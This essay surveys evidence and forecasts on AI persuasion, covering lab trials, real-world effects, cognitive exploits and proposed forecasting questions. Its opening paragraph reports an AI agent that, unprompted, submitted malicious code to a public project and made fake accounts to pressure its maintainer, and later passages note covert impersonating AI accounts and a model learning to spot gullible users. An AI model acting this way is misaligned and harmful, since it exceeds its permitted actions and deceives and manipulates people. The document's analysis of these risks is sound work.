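In laboratory trials, researchers usually tell the AI whom to persuade. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise at the AI Security Institute, a model used persuasion without being told to. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with several models, giving them open internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake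 accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute says no harm resulted.

Human attackers had done much the same. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake complained to the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, that he was working too slowly. He gave more control to a helpful volunteer, who later added a hidden backdoor. Both cases rely on the herd principle. The model may have learned the tactic from accounts of the earlier attack. One incident is not enough to estimate how often models would do this, but it shows that an AI can pick a known exploit to suit its purpose without anyone suggesting it.

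### Why so little is visible outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI has affected elections or public opinion, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. We might expect such effects if AI is better than experts at changing minds. The paper's proposed explanation is that AI can win an argument but can't make people listen to it.

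Simon also thinks that attention is the bottleneck, and the cost of campaigning supports this view. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional methods. AI makes the argument almost free, yet the total falls by only a quarter to a half. Most of the remaining cost probably goes to getting people into the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by paying people about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation.

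The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation decision.

Linch goes further and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He places AI between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) largely repeats this assessment, placing AI within the human range. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Linch counts building relationships, holding the public's attention and creating new ideologies as persuasion, and a short text debate tests none of these.

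Linch also describes a case where AI did better outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users, whereas in OpenAI's test the same model's arguments ranked above only about 78% of human ones. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counselor, which no ethical trial would allow, so laboratory trials may underestimate what a dishonest AI can do. But the forum's members had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Impersonation is also one of the oldest recorded fraud techniques.

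The lack of visible effects is hard to interpret, because a covert campaign could change votes without being detected, and fraud figures probably undercount the use of AI. AISI's review lists state-linked groups that used AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremists who used it to recruit. These reports show that people are using AI to influence others, but not how well it works.

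The attention bottleneck also limits some persuaders much more than others. A political campaign has to find its audience, while hundreds of millions of people start conversations with a popular chatbot every week. The company that runs it would not need to pay anyone to listen if it wanted to favor a product or a policy. A single conversation would leave only a small effect after some months, but people use these chatbots repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future trials to test whether the effects add up.

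## Arguments and forecasts about exploits that AI may find

So far, chatbots have changed minds mostly with methods people already knew. Nobody has published a search broad enough to show whether more capable AI would find new exploits, so forecasts rest largely on argument. Some people expect AI to find a great many, others expect almost none, and still others think AI could become dangerously persuasive without finding any.

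### Flaws that only mass data would reveal

In 2023, some people worried about AI argued that many exploits remain to be found. They reasoned that natural selection assembled the human mind piecemeal, for a world very different from today's, so it should be as full of flaws as old, much-patched software. On this view, psychologists have missed most of these flaws because they could run few experiments and had to guess in advance what might work. Social media companies don't have to guess, because they record billions of hours of behavior, down to how fast people scroll, and a bandit algorithm can try combinations of posts until one has the desired effect.

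The main example is the *clown attack*, in which someone makes an idea repellent by arranging for low-status people to be its most visible supporters. If the loudest people discussing a government scandal are cranks, others may avoid the subject for fear of looking like cranks. The argument gives a probability of more than 70% that clown attacks are common and that governments use them deliberately. It lists several political controversies as suspected cases but documents none of them.

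People do judge ideas by who supports them. In a Cold War experiment, researchers described a plan for nuclear disarmament to American pedestrians. When the researchers attributed it to President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was at least fair to the United States, compared with 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But critics point out that anyone with a disreputable accomplice could have staged a clown attack at any time in history. Because people could find this technique without mass data, it is weak evidence that mass data would reveal others.

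Large samples are also most useful for finding small effects. Detecting a rise in some response from 5% to 5.1% takes about 750,000 people per version, while a rise from 5% to 50% would be obvious with about 20. To find an effect that large, a company needs many different messages to try. With 100 million users, it could test five million messages on 20 people each and then retest the most promising ones. Language models have made it cheap to write that many messages, which strengthens this part of the argument.

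According to the argument, public evidence is lacking because such methods work only in secret. That is possible, since companies publish few of their A/B tests, but it also means that a lack of evidence could never count against the claim. A related claim, that the effectiveness of psychological research and manipulation grows tenfold every four years, is easier to check. At that rate, a technique that worked on 1% of people would work on everyone eight years later, so the trend could not last long even if it were real.

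### The comparison with move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any expert would have. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* argues that people had explored only a small part of Go in 2,500 years, and that the same may be true of persuasion. It also draws a comparison with software, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times.

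The essay uses clickbait as its example from persuasion, and dates headlines such as "You Won't Believe What Happens Next" to 2013, when the website Upworthy began testing headlines on a large scale. But 19th-century novelists who published in installments already ended chapters in suspense, so Upworthy found at most a new way to exploit the same weakness.

Upworthy is also one of the few companies to have released its tests, more than 32,000 of them. Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed these records in 2023 and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, which would take a rate of 1.4% to about 1.43%. That gain is useful to a publisher, but it is not a discovery comparable to AlphaGo's move 37. Upworthy's advantage also didn't last. After Facebook changed its feed in December 2013, Upworthy's audience fell by nearly half within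 two months.

A program also gets much better feedback from Go than from people. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A 14-minute conversation in the largest persuasion trials cost £2.80, so 4.9 million of them would cost about £14 million. A large AI company could afford that, and a popular chatbot already has more than 4.9 million conversations every day.

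Measuring whether persuasion worked is a bigger obstacle for AI than getting enough conversations. A Go program gets a clear result at the end of each game, but it would take months to find out whether a chatbot had changed someone's mind for good. If AI finds an unexpected persuasion technique, comparable to AlphaGo's move 37, it will more likely be in sales or fraud, where a payment shows within minutes that an attempt succeeded.

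### Control of the mind or junk food

A zero-day in software can give an attacker complete control of a computer. Critics of comparing zero-days to exploits in human cognition argue that people are much more robust, and that the human counterpart is something like junk food, which might make a person eat 5% more calories a day.

The 5% was only an illustration, and the true effect may be larger. In a 2019 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, 20 people spent two weeks each on ultra-processed and minimally processed diets, eating as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, an increase of roughly a fifth. The comparison is still apt, because nobody in the trial lost control of themselves. But it is less reassuring than the critics intended, since a modest effect can do a lot of harm if it acts on most people every day.

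Others object that existing techniques already come close to controlling people. People have given their savings, and sometimes their lives, to religions, parties and nations. But such sacrifices mostly result from years of belonging to a group, and even intensive recruitment fails with most people. The Unification Church has often been accused of brainwashing, but the sociologist Eileen Barker found that of more than 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in and around London in 1979, about nine in ten did not join. Most of those who joined left within two years.

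Barker's figures suggest that recruiters can come close to controlling people, but only a small minority and usually not for long. A recruiter who could identify that minority in advance would have far more success with the same workshops. AI could realistically help with this, since a language model trained on user approval has already learned to identify gullible users in simulations.

### Evolved vigilance

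Hugo Mercier also starts from evolution but reaches the opposite conclusion, that people are not generally gullible. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people must, on average, benefit from listening to others, because otherwise they would have evolved to stop listening, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. In his view, people therefore became good at checking whether a claim fits what they know and whether its source is competent and well-meaning.

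The Korean War was a harsh test of this view. Chinese and North Korean captors spent months trying to convert American prisoners to communism. Only 21 of more than 4,000 survivors refused to go home, although more prisoners had cooperated in smaller ways.

Mercier's argument has gaps that an exploit could use. People can benefit on average and still lose heavily in particular cases, which swindlers exploit. Vigilance also applies to what people are told, so it offers little protection against a slot machine or a cancellation page, which can work without convincing anyone of anything. Finally, people evolved to judge other people, and *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that training AI to be useful may also give it characteristics that bypass this vigilance. For example, a long, fluent answer from a person is usually a sign of effort or knowledge, but an AI can write one about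 anything in seconds.

That proposal is a hypothesis, but the conspiracy-theory trials by Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that vigilance can fail with AI. However, a prompt correction more than reversed the rise in belief in those trials. Vigilance seems to work well when someone supplies the facts and poorly when the persuader is the only source.

### Whether trained persuaders are near the limit

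Evolution may have improved persuaders as well as listeners, since people who could win allies and partners had more children. Culture has improved persuaders too. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) raises the possibility that AI will add little to persuasion because whole industries have long worked on refining it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people work in teams with simple software. They argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They think persuasion is one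 of these tasks and chess is not, which is why machines far surpass people at chess.

The condition about self-interest excludes most of the existing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in some tests people only report whether they believe a claim, while in others they are asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. The same objection applies to the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI has beaten professionals at changing opinions and raising small donations, but neither result contradicts the prediction.

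Two findings give reason to doubt that people are near the limit. In the hospital phishing study, the most effective email fooled 17 times as many employees as the least effective one, and all the emails used familiar tricks. In the gym and vaccination trials, experts could not predict which program or message would work best. If experts can't recognize the best option, they are unlikely to be using it already. But part of the difference between the top few options may be luck, which AI could not predict no matter how skilled it was.

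The prediction also depends on how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave open. In short text conversations, AI's whole lead over coached debaters disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. If slow typing counts as a minor limitation, the prediction is arguably holding up so far; otherwise, it is arguably already in trouble.

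### Superhuman persuasion without new exploits

Linch thinks the search for new exploits is largely irrelevant. Linch's standard for superhuman persuasion is an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and an AI could meet it with methods those men would have recognized. A related argument is that no single person is the best at everything. A preacher, a salesman and an old friend can each persuade people whom the others would not, so an AI that equaled the most persuasive human for each listener would be more persuasive overall than any of them.

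This last step assumes that tailoring the approach to each person makes a big difference. The chatbot trials that Simon describes found little benefit from tailoring, but each participant had only one conversation, while an old friend has had years to learn what matters to someone.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive without manipulating anyone. The easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that benefits them and show them true evidence for it. Suppose two cars would suit a buyer equally well, but the AI's owner earns £50 from one and £1,000 from the other. The AI can honestly recommend the second car, and the buyer loses nothing. The buyer would be worse off only if the AI hid a third car that was better than both, which would be the familiar trick of leaving out inconvenient facts. An AI that could find millions of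 such opportunities would have great influence without using any exploits.

A third version of the argument is that an AI about as good as a competent canvasser could have an effect that no team of canvassers could match, because it could talk to so many more people. To hold 14-minute conversations with 100 million people, a campaign would need about 12,000 canvassers working full time for a year. An AI could do it in days if people were willing to talk to it. If it changed the decisions of only 1% of them, it would change the decisions of a million people.

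Scale matters less if rival campaigns use equally good AI, because their efforts may largely cancel out. People may also become wary when everyone they meet online wants to persuade them. These defenses work best in public contests such as elections, where opponents can see and answer each other. They are much weaker against fraud, and against a chatbot that slightly favors its owner's interests in private conversations, because no opponent is present to object.

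The view that AI needs no new exploits has the best evidence so far, because experiments have already measured the effects it relies on. But those effects fade within months, and it is unclear whether repeated conversations would make them last.

### Predictions so far

Tadepalli quotes two well-known predictions by heads of AI companies. In October 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman in general intelligence. In October 2026, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote that many people would be "one-shotted" by extremely persuasive superintelligences, and that he might be one of them.

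Linch became less confident in Altman's ordering in December 2026. After new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch thought it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI research was fully automated. Linch also rated the persuasion skill of mid-2026 AI between the expert level and the best humans in laboratory tests, but lower outside them.

None of these predictions, including the one by Narayanan and Kapoor, includes a date, a probability or a way to decide whether it came true. Altman's could already count as correct if "superhuman" means beating champion debaters in a text conversation, but not if it means beating Bill Clinton at politics. The predictions also don't cover whether AI would discover anything new, which needs separate questions.

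### Three questions that could be settled

A useful forecasting question has a deadline and a result that both sides would accept. The following three questions cover new weaknesses, new techniques and stronger use of known exploits.

- *New weakness*: By the end of 2030, will two independent teams, each testing at least 2,500 people, find that a message or design devised by AI makes people at least 5 percentage points more likely to choose an option that loses them money, and will a panel of five psychologists agree that nobody had described the weakness before 2027?
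- *New technique*: By the end of 2028, will MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use against computer systems, add a technique for deceiving people that, according to the reports it cites, an AI system devised?
- *Stronger use of known exploits*: If researchers publish a preregistered trial by the end of 2028 in which AI and trained human persuaders each try to talk at least 1,250 people into the worse of two real investments, will the AI succeed at least 5 percentage points more often?

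For the question about weaknesses, the panel needs a rule about how broadly to describe them, because no weakness would count as new under a vague enough description. The panel could count an earlier description only if it specifies both the trigger and the response. "People obey instructions" would then not count as an earlier description of people's habit of following computer instructions they do not understand. By the count used earlier, psychologists described only about two usable weaknesses in the 2010s, though that count is probably too low. If the panel answered yes by 2030, that would therefore be a clear change from the recent pace.

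The question about techniques needs no panel, because MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the catalogue, decides what to add. People devised about one new fraud technique every three years between 2013 and 2024, so a new entry alone would not be surprising. It would be hard to show that an AI devised it, because criminals rarely explain where their ideas come from. A "no" would therefore be weaker evidence than a "yes". The catalogue would also leave out anything that a shop or a companion app invented.

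The question about known exploits tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Participants would choose with real money, and the researchers could repay any losses afterwards. If human persuaders succeed with 20% of people, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a 25% success rate for the AI. The question is conditional on the trial being run, because it may never be run. Without that condition, a low forecast could mean either that forecasters expect AI to fail or that they expect no ethics committee to approve the trial.

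Researchers could learn more from the same trial by adding a third group in which the AI is limited to human speed and length. If the AI won only without these limits, that would suggest its advantage came from how fast and how much it writes. If it also won with them, it would probably be doing something the experts were not, and its transcripts would be a good place to look for a new technique.

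### Early signs to watch

Some measurements could change well before any of these questions is settled.

| Sign | Latest figure | Change to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over coached debaters at human speed | none | a clear lead |
| Effect of one AI conversation after 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points | a lasting effect from repeated conversations |
| Voters who reply to a campaign's chatbot | 1.7% in one 2026 campaign | reply rates several times higher |
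| Reach of covert influence operations that use AI | none of five above level 2 of 6 in 2024 | level 4, where mainstream media repeat the claims |
| Use of AI in sales, marketing and similar work | normal for office jobs | use as heavy as in programming |

The chatbot figure comes from Tadepalli's review of the 2026 US midterm elections. Few voters replied, but 10% to 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, far longer than most canvassers get. That is only about 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations per million voters contacted. If campaigns learned to raise the reply rate, the effects seen in the laboratory could start to matter in elections.

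Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about persuasion by AI, because the money mostly paid for ordinary advertisements that AI had helped to make, and many other things could have moved voters or misled the pollsters. If the advertisements had gained Republicans half a point, the effect would have been too small to detect in the results.

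The figure for influence operations is older and comes from OpenAI's first report on them. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The figure for sales and marketing is Linch's impression rather than a survey result, but it is worth tracking because companies that depend on persuasion would have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly if it clearly outperformed their staff.

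The most useful direct evidence of a new weakness would be a design or message that keeps working on new groups of people after researchers have removed every feature they thought explained it. None of the signs in the table would reveal a new weakness directly. Companies are the most likely to find such a design or message because they run the most tests. Regulators who can demand records of A/B tests could ask for the results that the companies' staff failed to explain.
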